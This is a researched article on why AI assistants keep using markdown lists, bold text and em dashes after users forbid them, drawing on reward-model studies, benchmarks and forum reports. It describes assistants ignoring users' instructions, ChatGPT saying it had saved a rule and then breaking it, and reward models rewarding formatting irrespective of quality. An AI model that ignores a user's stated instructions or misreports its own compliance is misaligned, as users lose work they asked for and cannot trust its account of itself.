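# Why AI assistants keep using lists, headers and bold text after being told not to

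## Formatting instructions and how assistants learn to format

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often answer with headers, bullet points and bold text. When a user asks for plain prose instead, the assistant usually complies, but sometimes the formatting comes back. In an invented example, a user who is moving to Lisbon asks how to find a flat there and adds "no lists, please". The assistant answers in prose, and does so again when the user asks about deposits and then about neighbourhoods. But when the user asks what to bring to a viewing, the assistant replies with six bullet points, each starting with a phrase in bold, even though the user never withdrew the request.

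A formatting instruction is a request by a user or developer about the visual form of an answer, such as "No lists, please." An assistant may follow that instruction at first, then return to bullets three replies later. A strong habit of writing bullets, learned in training, would not by itself explain the change, because the habit was presumably just as strong when the assistant was writing prose.

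### Markdown and what breaks the rule

A language model writes plain text and marks headers and bullets with markdown, a notation that John Gruber published in 2004. A pound sign (#) at the start of a line marks a header, a hyphen or an asterisk marks a bullet, a number with a full stop marks an item in a numbered list, and double asterisks around a phrase mark bold. The ChatGPT and Claude apps convert these symbols into formatting. Plenty of other software does not, so the reader sees the symbols themselves, such as asterisks around phrases in a text message or pound signs in a web form. For that reason, GPT-5 answers without markdown by default when developers reach it through OpenAI's API, the interface for building its models into other software. *FYI*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, passes on the company's guidance.

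*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) counted headings, bullet points, numbered lists and bold text as violations. Any one of these breaks an instruction to use no markdown, but "no lists" still allows bold, so the Lisbon user could object to the six bullets but not, strictly, to the bold phrases. A model can also follow the rule literally and still annoy people, in a way that a program searching for markdown symbols would not catch. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, the blogger Breunig (2026) complained that two Claude models "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", by which he meant curt points packed into dense paragraphs.

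The em dash is a borderline case of formatting. It isn't part of markdown's syntax, which uses hyphens for bullets and rows of hyphens for dividing lines. Freeburg nevertheless regards it as markdown "leaking into prose", because it can divide text as markdown's structural marks do but is also ordinary punctuation, so it survives a ban on formatting. When Freeburg told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to avoid markdown, its headers, bullets and bold disappeared, but its em dashes only fell from 10.62 to 9.10 per 1,000 words. This result can be explained without Freeburg's theory, since an instruction about headers and bullets gives a model little reason to drop a punctuation mark. GPT-4.1 did break a rule about punctuation in a separate run, where Freeburg banned em dashes by name and it still wrote 3.86 per 1,000 words.

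### Where the habit can come from

Companies build an assistant in stages, and a habit of formatting can enter at any of them.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Some of the training text is markdown. Freeburg points to GitHub, where programmers write their documentation in markdown, and argues that companies increase its share further when they select for well-organised text. This is plausible, but Freeburg had no count of how much training text is markdown, and the companies do not publish one. Freeburg did find that one base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, used 28 markdown features in ten essays. The assistant version used 5, so the later stages of training do not always add formatting.

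Next, in instruction tuning, the developer trains the base model further on requests paired with good answers. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which responds as an assistant. If the sample answers contain bullets, the model learns to use them. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* that a model trained on another model's answers can also pick up that model's habits. They trained a classifier to tell which of four instruction-tuned models had written a text, and it was right 96.3% of the time. When they asked the models for plain text only, it was still right 91.4% of the time. Formatting is therefore one of a model's recognisable habits, but the classifier was almost as accurate without it.

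The company then collects preference judgements, in which people or another model choose the better of two answers to the same request. In existing collections of such judgements, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found that both humans and GPT-4 favoured answers with bold text and lists, GPT-4 more strongly. The winning answers were also longer, so length could have explained some of the preference. To isolate the effect of formatting, the team took answers that contained bold or a list, removed only that formatting, and had automated judges compare the two versions, with 200 pairs for each feature. A judge indifferent to format would choose the formatted version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose it 89.5% of the time for bold and about 76% for lists.

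Human taste is less uniform than this might suggest. One of the test sets in *BiasReducer* (2026) consists of real comparisons in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much markdown, and the person chose the shorter one anyway. (The selection keeps only such cases, so it gives no idea how common they are.)

Developers use the judgements to train a reward model to score the chosen answers above the rejected ones, so anything that tends to accompany a chosen answer can raise the score, including bold text. Zhang and colleagues put six openly available preference models through the same test as GPT-4. Five chose the bold version between 77.5% and 99.25% of the time, while the sixth, Zephyr, chose it only 37.5% of the time. For lists, the results ranged from no preference to choosing the list version 93.5% of the time. One of the six was a version of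 another that researchers had retrained to try to remove several known biases, but it chose lists more often than the original did, 84% of the time compared with 68.5%.

Very little data is enough to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues deleted every example with the relevant formatting from a training set, and the resulting reward model was almost neutral about lists, at 51%. When they added examples in which the list version always won, making up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same share of examples favoring bold raised the figure for bold from 57.5% to 88%. A later experiment in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added similarly small amounts and ended at 89% for bold and 92.5% for lists.

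Format is harder to separate from content when the answers also differ in quality. RM-Bench, a benchmark that appears in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), addresses this by presenting each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. A reward model that judges answers by content should choose the correct one in any style, while one that relies on appearance will do badly when only the wrong answer has markdown.

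In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can add bold much more easily than it can improve what it says, so a modest bias in the scores can grow. They tested a related method, direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant on the best and worst of several of its own answers. Their starting model already used a lot of bold and lists, and it used more of both after training with each of the four reward models, including the one without planted examples.

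These experiments show a bias toward formatting when nobody has ruled it out. They did not include requests for plain text, so they don't show whether a reward model gives an answer a lower score for using bullets that the user has forbidden.

A trained model's learned default is the format it uses when nobody specifies one. A company may choose this default deliberately, rather than leave it as an accident of the rewards used in training. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, includes default guidance on formatting. In a 2024 version, preserved in DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*, markdown was the default for chat, and developers could switch to a setting with minimal formatting. Defaults also change from model to model. Anthropic warns developers in *Prompting best practices* that Claude Fable 5.1 already formats less than earlier models, so an old rule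 against bullets can now remove structure that the content needs.

### Four explanations

The first possible explanation is that the learned default outweighs the instruction. If so, failures should appear in the first reply, and repeating the instruction should not help much. Failures should be most common in models that format heavily without being asked, and for material that those models nearly always put in bullets. Requests that agree with the default should almost never fail. The delay before the failure in the Lisbon conversation counts against this explanation. However, "what should I bring?" may invite a list more strongly than a question about neighbourhoods does, so a proper test has to ask the same question early and late in the conversation.

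Another possibility is that the instruction loses influence as the conversation grows, a decline known as drift. If so, early replies should follow the instruction and later ones should break it more often. Drift should also affect instructions unrelated to formatting, and a reminder should restore obedience. OpenAI's GPT-5 guidance recommends repeating a markdown instruction every three to five user messages if the model stops following it. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) describes a reminder that the company can attach to a user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions over long conversations. Neither company gives a measured failure rate alongside these precautions.

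With GPT-5, an instruction to use markdown can also fade. Dartmouth's *Tips for Using the GPT-5 Family of Models* warns that without reminders the model may go back to answering without markdown. Drift therefore lets the model return to its default, whether or not that includes bullets. Both explanations could apply in the Lisbon case, since drift would explain the timing and the learned default would explain the bullets.

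If distance from the instruction matters, so does where the software places the instruction. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* notes that one of the company's interfaces now puts a developer's top-level instructions after the conversation instead of before it. If the distance account is right, instructions placed there should lose less of their effect.

Another mechanism is copying. Language models continue patterns in their context, so a formatted reply, or a formatted document that the user pastes in, could lead to more formatting. Anthropic advises developers that removing markdown from a prompt can reduce markdown in the output, which is consistent with copying, though the advice concerns prompts and not the assistant's earlier replies. If copying is the cause, a long conversation in pure prose should stay in prose, while a single formatted reply should lead to more formatting even in a short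 conversation. Copying is therefore a poor explanation for the first slip in the Lisbon example, where every earlier reply was in prose, but it would better explain a fifth and sixth reply in bullets.

The remaining explanation is that the instructions were unclear or in conflict. "No lists" might have applied only to the question about finding a flat, and a request for things to bring is close to a request for a list. The application also usually supplies a system prompt, which contains instructions that the model receives before the conversation and the user does not see in the chat. In the Claude app's September 2026 prompt, Anthropic allows bullets where they help with clarity, but tells Claude always to leave them out if the person asks. In the previous version, as Breunig reproduces it, Anthropic told Claude to write reports and explanations without bullets even if nobody had asked.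 Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, concluded that Anthropic leaves parts of Claude's prompt unpublished, although he relied on the model's own account of what it had received.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when instructions conflict, the model should follow the source with the higher authority, so an assistant that gives a user unwanted bullets may be obeying the developer. If such conflicts are the main cause of unwanted formatting, failures should be concentrated in particular applications and around particular wordings, and should stop once somebody removes the conflict, even late in a long chat. Clearer wording should also help. Anthropic suggests asking for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" instead of forbidding markdown, which tells the model what to write.

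### What different evidence can separate

User reports come from the conditions that matter, real applications and long chats, but many factors vary at once in them, and someone who posts a screenshot seldom knows the full system prompt. People also post the failures and not the many replies that were fine. The reports therefore show that the problem exists but are weak evidence of how often it happens or why.

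Testing a single reply removes most of these complications. Freeburg sent each request with no system prompt and no earlier turns, so the model could not drift over a long conversation, copy a previous reply or follow a hidden rule from an application. Bullets under those conditions would point to the learned default or to a badly worded instruction. If there are no bullets, the default does not override a clear instruction in a fresh conversation, though it might still do so by the tenth reply.

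Tests over long conversations can measure a decline in compliance, but drift, copying of earlier replies, or new requests that conflict with the instruction could each explain it. To separate these causes, researchers need to repeat the instruction partway through, keep the earlier replies free of formatting, or hold the later questions constant. Testing instructions that ask for more formatting than the model's default would also help, since those should fail too if drift is the cause.

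Measurements of reward models show what training rewards, which is not quite the same as what the assistant does. A useful test of whether a learned preference for formatting outweighs an instruction must compare two answers to a user who asked for no formatting, one of which uses it anyway.

Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version can show whether the formatting was present before preference training. The tuned model has usually been through several later stages, so the comparison cannot identify which one changed the formatting. Base models also follow instructions poorly, so their use of bullets after being told not to is weak evidence about disobedience.

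Researchers can also train a model on verifiable constraints, which are rules a short program can check, such as "use no commas", and then test whether the model obeys formatting instructions more often. If it does, training can fix at least part of the failure. This would not identify the cause, because more practice at following instructions could help whether the cause is a strong default, drift or copying.

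## Reports from users, developers and AI companies

OpenAI's developer forum has many complaints about unwanted formatting, but few give the instruction, the model and the result together. *GPT-4o Markdown Output Issue* comes close. A developer using GPT-4o through the API posted it, probably in autumn 2024 judging by the thread's number, and shared the whole system instruction, which included the lines "Do NOT use markdown. Output must be in plain text only." The model's first reply was mostly free of markdown, but later ones were full of it. Someone suggested asking for plain text instead of forbidding markdown, much as Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* recommends, but the developer answered that neither wording had worked.

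The developer's instruction also asked for "short sentences or bullet points in plain text". People usually type plain-text bullets with the same hyphen or asterisk that markdown uses, so the developer may have asked for some of the unwanted markdown, though nobody can tell without a sample reply. The developer had also written much of the instruction as hyphenated lists, which gave the model a pattern to copy. Another forum member rewrote it as ordinary paragraphs and showed GPT-4o following the new version. But the demonstration covered only a first reply, and the developer's first replies had mostly been fine already. The same member warned that GPT-4o would not follow the instructions for long as the conversation grew.

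The timing still suggests drift more than a strong default. The model may also have copied formatting from its first reply, since a "mostly" clean reply could have contained a little markdown.

In the forum thread *GPT-4-o returns answers with Markdown*, another GPT-4o developer describes telling the model, probably in mid-2024, to write only plain text and to avoid templates containing double asterisks or triple pound signs. The instruction itself contained the forbidden symbols. The developer's sample answer also includes source labels, so the application was probably supplying documents, and any markdown in them could have carried over into the replies. Forum members suggested using a second prompt to remove the markdown, but the application displayed each answer while the model was still writing it.

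### Reminders and lapses

In *Chatgpt refuses to format responses correctly*, probably written in September 2024, a user complained about ChatGPT's formatting. The user's custom instructions, which apply to every chat, banned bold, numbered sections and lists, but ChatGPT still returned numbered lists with bold headings. When the user reminded it about bold, it apologised and used bold in the same reply.

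The reminder came only one message before that reply, so distance from the instruction cannot explain it. The model's learned default could explain it, and so could copying from the earlier replies, which were full of bold. The user also said that GPT-4o had been "perfect" until that week. If so, OpenAI may have changed the model or its hidden system prompt, and the complaint would be more about a particular update than a lasting feature of GPT-4o.

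In *The Battle Against Numbered Lists*, a thread made up mostly of jokes, one user reported asking for continuous writing in five different ways in the custom instructions. ChatGPT ignored them after three messages, and repeating the request in the chat held off the lists for only "a message or two". This looks like drift, though three messages is very early for an instruction to lose its effect. Another participant suggested using an API setting that makes chosen pieces of text less likely, instead of relying on instructions. Making "1" very unlikely would make it hard for the model to start a numbered list, but it could still use bullets.

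In *How to prevent GPT from outputting responses in Markdown format?*, rodrigomartinsfaria, who needed text for legal work in a word processor, reports that GPT kept using Markdown even when the prompt banned it at both the beginning and the end. Asking for "plain text with no formatting" also failed. Drift is an unlikely cause when the instruction comes at the end of the latest message, but a conflicting rule in ChatGPT's system prompt is possible.

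Other people in that thread reported more success. One found that the rule worked much better in ChatGPT's personalisation settings than in the chat. Another was delighted with a prompt that puts the whole answer in a code block, a box that displays text exactly as typed. But a code block is itself markdown, and the user still had to remove the symbols around it. None of them compared two wordings on the same request, so a fix that "worked perfectly" may have worked because of the question, the model version or luck.

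The Gemini reports are better evidence of drift, because the rule asked for more formatting. In *The Formatting Issues of Gemini 2.5*, RandomGuy wanted every answer to begin with a bold title, but Gemini left it out after the first few replies. A preference for markdown would have made Gemini more likely to keep the title. A Google representative replied that the model treats the conversation as a pattern to follow, and that the pattern sometimes breaks. This suggests copying as well, since after one reply omits the title, the next can follow its example. The representative advised putting the rule in the system instruction, where RandomGuy had apparently already put it, or repeating it every few turns, which OpenAI also recommends for GPT-5.

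The often-repeated claim that formatting rules lapse after about 30,000 tokens (just over 20,000 English words) rests on little evidence in these reports. It comes from RandomGuy, in *Why AI Forgets Formatting Rules*, so the two Gemini complaints are one person's experience. RandomGuy gave no prompt, transcript or model version. RandomGuy reports that the model loses formatting rules in particular, but a missing title is also much easier to notice than a lapse in tone.

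Similar complaints about ChatGPT continued through 2025. In *Custom GPTs not following instructions + no way to report it*, a researcher reported building detailed formatting rules into a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a particular job, which stopped following them in long sessions or after breaks. In *Custom Instructions Are Useless*, probably from late 2025, a user complained that ChatGPT went back to writing in clipped, stacked lines a few minutes after each correction.

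Some developers had the opposite problem. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have avoided markdown in the API since December 2024 unless the developer's message starts with the words "Formatting re-enabled". On the day OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, a developer complained in *`o3` / `o4-mini` Restore Markdown Formatting* that they had added those words and still got plain text. Later, in *Markdown Formatting Issues with GPT-5*, a developer who asked for markdown often got none. Someone replied that OpenAI inserts a system message ahead of the developer's own. A default of plain text can explain these failures, as can a conflict with instructions that the developer never saw, but a learned tendency to use bullets cannot.

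### The em dash

The best-known complaint about an ignored style rule concerns the em dash. Recruiters and LinkedIn users already treated it as a sign of AI writing by late 2024, according to *Who will speak for the em dash?* (Crick, 2026). The label "ChatGPT hyphen" followed in March 2025, after a podcast picked it up from a comment on a fashion brand's advertising.

Many users told ChatGPT to stop using em dashes. *ChatGPT's failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, a forum post probably from spring 2025, describes how ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed that it had saved the rule and then broke it in the same conversation. Another forum member suggested telling ChatGPT that it was a student whose professor would give a mark of zero for a single em dash, and added, "I know it is ridiculous, but sometimes it works".

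In a more telling post from the same thread, a user says they would select a sentence containing an em dash, ask ChatGPT to remove or replace the dash, and get back a sentence with an em dash. The instruction was recent and was the only request. ChatGPT's failure to follow it looks like a strong habit, although the selected sentence also gave the model an em dash to copy.

On 14 November 2025, shortly after the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" when a user's custom instructions forbid em dashes. OpenAI was more cautious on Threads, saying that ChatGPT was now "better" at avoiding them when instructed this way, heise's *Sam Altman* reported. The rule had to be in the settings, and Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* warned that asking in an ordinary message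 might not work.

Telling ChatGPT in its settings not to use em dashes did not always work either. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reported that users replying to Altman showed ChatGPT still using them. OpenAI had also made ChatGPT write a formal apology for "ruining the em dash", and the apology contained one. This is weak evidence, since the apology was about em dashes and OpenAI did not show that the custom instruction was switched on. Gizmodo guessed that OpenAI had given custom instructions more weight in general. This would explain why the fix depended on the settings, but OpenAI did not confirm it, and the news reports gave no counts of em dashes from before and after the change.

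Altman's announcement was about whether ChatGPT obeys instructions to avoid em dashes, and it did not change how often ChatGPT uses them by default. Newer models' defaults have since changed. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 used about 99% fewer em dashes than its predecessor without being told to avoid them. Users of that model seldom need to give the instruction, so there are fewer chances to see whether the model would obey it. Public suspicion of em dashes has been slower to change. *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026) recounts that in May 2026 people accused Nike of using AI because a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner contained an em dash.

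### Reports on current models

Complaints like those from 2024 are hard to find about the models of late 2026. There is no well-known report about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 like the one from the developer whose plain-text rule failed on the second reply. Users still make general complaints, for example in *Prioritize Reliability Alongside New Models*, a forum request to OpenAI for more consistent behaviour. Recent material on formatting mostly covers what models do without formatting instructions.

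OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns developers that Astra "tends to use lists, tables and Markdown" so that readers can scan its answers, and advises those who want prose to ask for it. OpenAI also says Astra follows instructions better than its earlier models. If both claims are right, a model can have a strong formatting habit and still drop it on request, which would be evidence against the idea that the habit outweighs the instruction. But OpenAI is describing its own product, and it gives no figures for formatting.

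Developers can also cause this problem by copying a company's advice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* calls the model "highly steerable" on format and offers a sample instruction to respect users who ask for no bullets or headers "unless there is a strong reason not to". A developer who pastes this in gives the model permission to overrule the user. The user cannot see the exception, so if the model then uses bullets, the user would reasonably think it had ignored the request.

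A company's instructions to its own model are indirect evidence of how the model used to behave. Willison compares a system prompt to a warning sign, whose existence suggests that somebody once did what it warns against. In the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic told Claude to avoid "over-formatting" with bold, headers and lists, and added a rule for cases where users ask for no bullet points. By Willison's reasoning, this suggests that Claude had been formatting too much. It is less clear that Claude had been disregarding users' requests, since Anthropic might have added that rule as a precaution.

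### Claude's account of its own habits

Jeff Dolven of Princeton asked Claude to describe its default style, in a conversation he printed on 3 January 2026. Claude replied, "Despite instructions to minimize formatting, my default pull is toward structure" (Dolven 2026, in *LLM-shaped evolution of prose*). It attributed this to training on heavily formatted web pages and a wish to make information easy to navigate, and described the urge as "almost anxious".

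Claude seems to admit here that its learned default conflicts with the instruction, but some parts of the statement deserve more trust than others. Dolven had not told Claude to minimise formatting, so Claude was probably referring to Anthropic's system prompt, which had such a rule for Opus 4.5 (the transcript does not identify the version). A model can report text it has just received, and outsiders can check this report against what Anthropic published.

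Claude's description of the habit can also be checked by counting. Claude told Dolven that it used em dashes liberally, in a sentence that contained two. The evidence on bullets was weaker, because Dolven's question had invited an answer about them by mentioning them as an example, and Claude replied in paragraphs that opened with labels such as "Syntax". Its later replies used heavy visual structure, but only after Dolven had asked for a style that broke with ordinary prose.

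Claude's explanation of the cause is the weakest evidence, because Claude has no record of its training to consult. Many people have written online that assistants use so many bullets because of the web or their training, and a model that had read those discussions could give the same answer whether or not it had anything like a "pull" toward formatting. The ChatGPT users had already found that when ChatGPT apologized for using bold or said it had saved a rule, this did not predict how it would format its next sentence.

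### Hidden prompts and changing models

RandomGuy put the chance of Gemini following the title rule at one in twenty. This is the closest any of these complaints comes to a failure rate, but it is an impression. Calculating a real rate would require knowing how many conversations included a formatting instruction, and only the companies can count those. The complaints may also overrepresent instructions that work at first and then lapse, because users may be more annoyed by that than by an instruction that fails at once, which they may just reword. Heavy users with long chats probably post more as well, so forums could make this drift look more common than it is.

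Willison (2026) noted in April that Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing the system prompts for its chat products, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI's system prompt told ChatGPT to use the headers that a user had banned. API users write their own system instructions, which makes their reports easier to interpret, but the GPT-5 thread suggests that even they may not see all the instructions the model receives.

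Companies also update models without renaming them. The ChatGPT user who got apologies in bold said the trouble had started that week, and RandomGuy wrote of Gemini, "I don't know what changed". When a model suddenly stops following an unchanged instruction, the cause could be new training, a new system prompt or a run of questions that happened to invite lists. To tell these apart, someone would have to rerun the same conversation on the old and new versions. Google's representative asked RandomGuy for a reproducible example, but RandomGuy sent only the title rule, without a conversation.

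## Controlled tests of a single reply

Freeburg's experiment had no long instructions or earlier turns of conversation, either of which could have caused the trouble that developers reported with GPT-4o. In February and March 2026, Freeburg asked twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and DeepSeek for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. Each model wrote about each topic twice, once without any formatting instruction and once with two extra sentences: "Write in flowing prose paragraphs only." and "Do not use any markdown formatting, headers, bullet points, bold text, or lists."

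Without the instruction, ten of the twelve models used some markdown. GPT-4.1 used the most, at 6.27 features per 1,000 words. With the instruction, eleven models used none. The exception was Claude Haiku 3.5, whose rate fell from 5.36 to 0.9. That is about nine features across ten essays, and they could all have come from one list.

Two of the eleven successes are weak evidence, because GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B used no markdown even without the instruction. The most informative models are the five that used more than five markdown features per 1,000 words without the instruction. Four of them used none when given it, including GPT-4o, the model in the forum complaints. This fits the report from the developer who got mostly markdown-free replies at first and replies full of markdown later.

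So models that have learned to use markdown by default generally still follow a clear ban on it in a first reply. But this was an easy test, because people normally write essays in paragraphs, and even GPT-4.1 averaged only about six markdown features per essay. A request for packing advice or a comparison of three phones would invite a list much more strongly. The instruction was also unusually thorough. Unlike "No lists, please", it named every forbidden feature and described what to write instead.

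The samples were small too. A model that broke the rule in one essay out of ten would still produce ten clean essays in a row about a third of the time, so a score of zero does not rule out occasional failures. (Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about only three topics, because of limits on how often Freeburg could call it.)

### Em dashes under a direct ban

Freeburg retested four of the models with a third condition, which added "Do not use em dashes" to the ban on markdown. Markdown stayed at zero under both bans, but the number of em dashes per 1,000 words did not always fall to zero.

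| Condition | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Markdown banned | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Em dashes banned as well | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-4.1's result is good evidence that a habit can survive an explicit instruction, because the rule was short and unambiguous and there was no earlier conversation for the model to copy. The ban removed two-thirds of the em dashes, but GPT-4.1 still used them slightly more often than the eight published human essays Freeburg used as a baseline, which averaged 3.23 per 1,000 words.

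One plausible reason a model drops every bullet but keeps some dashes is that it has more chances to use a dash. It chooses the layout of an essay a few times at most, whereas almost every sentence has a place where a dash could go. Even if the model avoids a dash nearly every time, a few will appear in a thousand words.

Freeburg also asked for 5,000-word essays on three topics. GPT-4.1 used 14.03 em dashes per 1,000 words without instructions and 6.97 with dashes banned by name. The ban removed about half the dashes from the long essays, compared with about two-thirds from the short ones. The instruction might have less effect as it gets further back in the text, or the model might be copying dashes it has already written. Three topics are too few to conclude much more.

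Claude Opus 4.6 almost stopped using em dashes when told not to use markdown, before anyone had mentioned dashes. Freeburg's theory that em dashes survive such a ban because they are ordinary punctuation does not easily explain this. Claude may have taken the request for unformatted prose as a request for a plainer style in general. Whatever the reason, GPT-4.1's behaviour is not common to all models, and GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company, did not share it.

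### Before and after tuning

Freeburg's comparison of the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B did not include an instruction to avoid markdown. The number of markdown features in the essays fell from 28 to 5, or from about 3.4 to 0.5 per 1,000 words.

This comparison may be unreliable. The tuned model used 1.91 features per 1,000 words in the main experiment, more than three times its rate here, so counts from ten essays can vary a lot with the run or the set-up. Freeburg ran the base comparison on a compressed copy of the model. The base model may also have treated the prompt as the start of a web page and continued it with a title and section headings.

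Sun and colleagues found signs of the opposite pattern. In another version of their classifier test, they replaced every word in the models' answers with a placeholder, leaving only the markdown. The classifier identified the right model 77.7% of the time for instruction-tuned models but only 38.5% for base models. The researchers say this is probably because base models tend to write plain text. Llama 3.1 8B may therefore be unusual, or the essay prompt may have led it to imitate formatted pages.

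### Instructions that go against training habits

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test. It is named after IFEval, a widely used set of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The team, which included people with long experience of preparing training data, listed the conventions that human annotators follow when they write model answers. They then reversed each convention to produce instructions that would rarely appear in training data. One type of question asks for deliberate spelling mistakes, and another asks for code without comments. Experts wrote the first questions, language models produced more, and people reviewed the results. The final set has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Language models grade the answers, and after the team tuned them, they agreed with human experts 98% of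 the time.

The formatting questions ask for content that usually comes as a list and forbid the list. One wants ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, with no bullets, no numbering and no division into paragraphs. The paper counts 82 such questions across the two languages, although its percentages only work out if there were 99 in each, so it may have swapped this count with the one for code. These are some of the formatting scores, in per cent:

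| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 72.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.7 | 70.7 |
| o3 (high effort) | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 57.9 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.6 | 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 49.7 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 47.5 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 29.3 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 21.7 | 38.7 |
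| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 16.0 | 28.3 |

These figures seem to contradict Freeburg's. GPT-4.1 wrote ten essays there without any markdown, but it failed more than half of the questions here. The subject matter probably explains some of the difference, since ten tips are more list-like than an essay, but the ban on paragraphs may explain much of it.

The paper includes three failed answers to formatting questions. In the first, Claude Opus 4 was asked to describe planning a week's trip without "a list or segmented form". It wrote several paragraphs of ordinary prose and was marked as failing because of the paragraph breaks. Doubao, ByteDance's model, failed a nearly identical question for the same reason. Most users who ask for no lists would have been happy with either answer.

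The third failure is closer to what people complain about. Someone asked GPT-OSS-120B for at least 23 high-protein foods and told it to "strictly avoid using bullet point format". It answered with a numbered list. The user plainly wanted prose, even though numbers are not technically bullets. Freeburg did not try this kind of question, which calls for many separate items, each needing a short comment.

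The scores are therefore a poor estimate of how often models use lists after being told not to. They are better evidence that instructions against a model's training habits are harder to follow than ordinary ones. Qwen3-235B Instruct ranked fifth among the tested models on the original IFEval but fifteenth on *Inverse IFEval*. The difficulty also varies by habit, as the same model scored 85.4% in English on writing code without comments, compared with 21.7% on formatting.

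The models could usually comply, though they often failed to on the first attempt. When the team took the best of 32 answers to each question, four of the five models they tried scored around 90% or higher over all eight types. This is what one would expect if the habit makes the wrong format more likely without making the right one impossible.

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found a milder version of the same effect in programming. Models followed more than 99% of the rules that agreed with their usual way of writing code, but their compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for rules that went against it, regardless of how the rules were encoded. That drop matters, but it is far smaller than the failure rates on *Inverse IFEval*, and it suggests that models usually follow an instruction even when it conflicts with a default.

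### Asking for lists instead

If models break formatting rules because they are biased toward lists, they should easily follow a rule that asks for one. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on business writing, such as marketing emails and internal memos. Each of their 4,000 prompts contained between 1 and 20 rules from a pool of 21, including "Organize the body content into lists using only dashes."

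Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction 99% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 97%, Mixtral 75%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 66%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 42% and Qwen3 8B 34%. A model listed as DeepSeek-R1 followed it only 7% of the time, but this was a compressed version with 8 billion parameters, so the figure is little evidence of how the much larger model usually called DeepSeek-R1 would do.

The result suggests that a model's default habits can override instructions to add formatting as well as instructions to avoid it, and that a preference for bullets cannot explain every formatting failure. But it depends heavily on how the program scored the answers. The program counted an answer as a success if at least half of its lines started with a dash. An email with a greeting, a few headings and a list of bullets could fail because too few of its lines were bullets, and a good list could fail because it used asterisks.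 A model might therefore score badly because it defaulted to prose or because it added more formatting than the rule allowed, and the percentages do not separate the two.

Other rules in the same prompt could also interfere. Some prompts asked for two or three paragraphs, or for the whole answer in JSON, a data format that leaves little room for a dashed list. But every model faced the same mixture of rules, so these conflicts cannot by themselves explain a gap between 99% and 7%. The program also does not seem to have marked the small DeepSeek model down by counting its reasoning as part of the answer. Another rule required a particular marker at the very start of the text, and the model passed that check 92% of the time.

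The two Llama models also took part in Freeburg's experiment, where neither used any markdown after being told not to. They could write lists or omit them on request. At least for these models, the default seems to be what the model does when nobody specifies a format, and an instruction can override it fairly easily.

### Whether reasoning helps

Many assistants now reason in writing before they answer. This could help them follow a formatting rule, because they can restate it in their reasoning, but it could also hurt, because the reasoning puts hundreds of words between the rule and the answer.

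Older evidence mostly shows that reasoning before answering makes models worse at following instructions of all kinds. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) told models to think step by step before answering the IFEval prompts. Compliance fell in 13 of 14 models. Llama 3 8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 90.6% to 90.2%. Models trained to reason also did slightly worse than their ordinary counterparts, with DeepSeek R1 scoring 83.3% against 85.2% for DeepSeek V3.

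The team then read the individual answers and found a different result for formatting. Reasoning tended to help with rules about structure, such as producing valid JSON or putting the whole answer in quotation marks, and with rules about words and characters that went against a model's usual habits, such as leaving off the final full stop. It did harm when a model focused on planning the content and broke a simple length limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke some other rule. In "no commas" tasks, for instance, the extra text sometimes contained commas.

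Li and colleagues used loose scoring, in which an answer can also pass after a program has removed some of its markup or its first or last line. This is sensible for checking whether the model wrote enough words, but it limits what these totals can show about markdown, because an answer can pass despite stray asterisks that a user who asked for plain text would object to.

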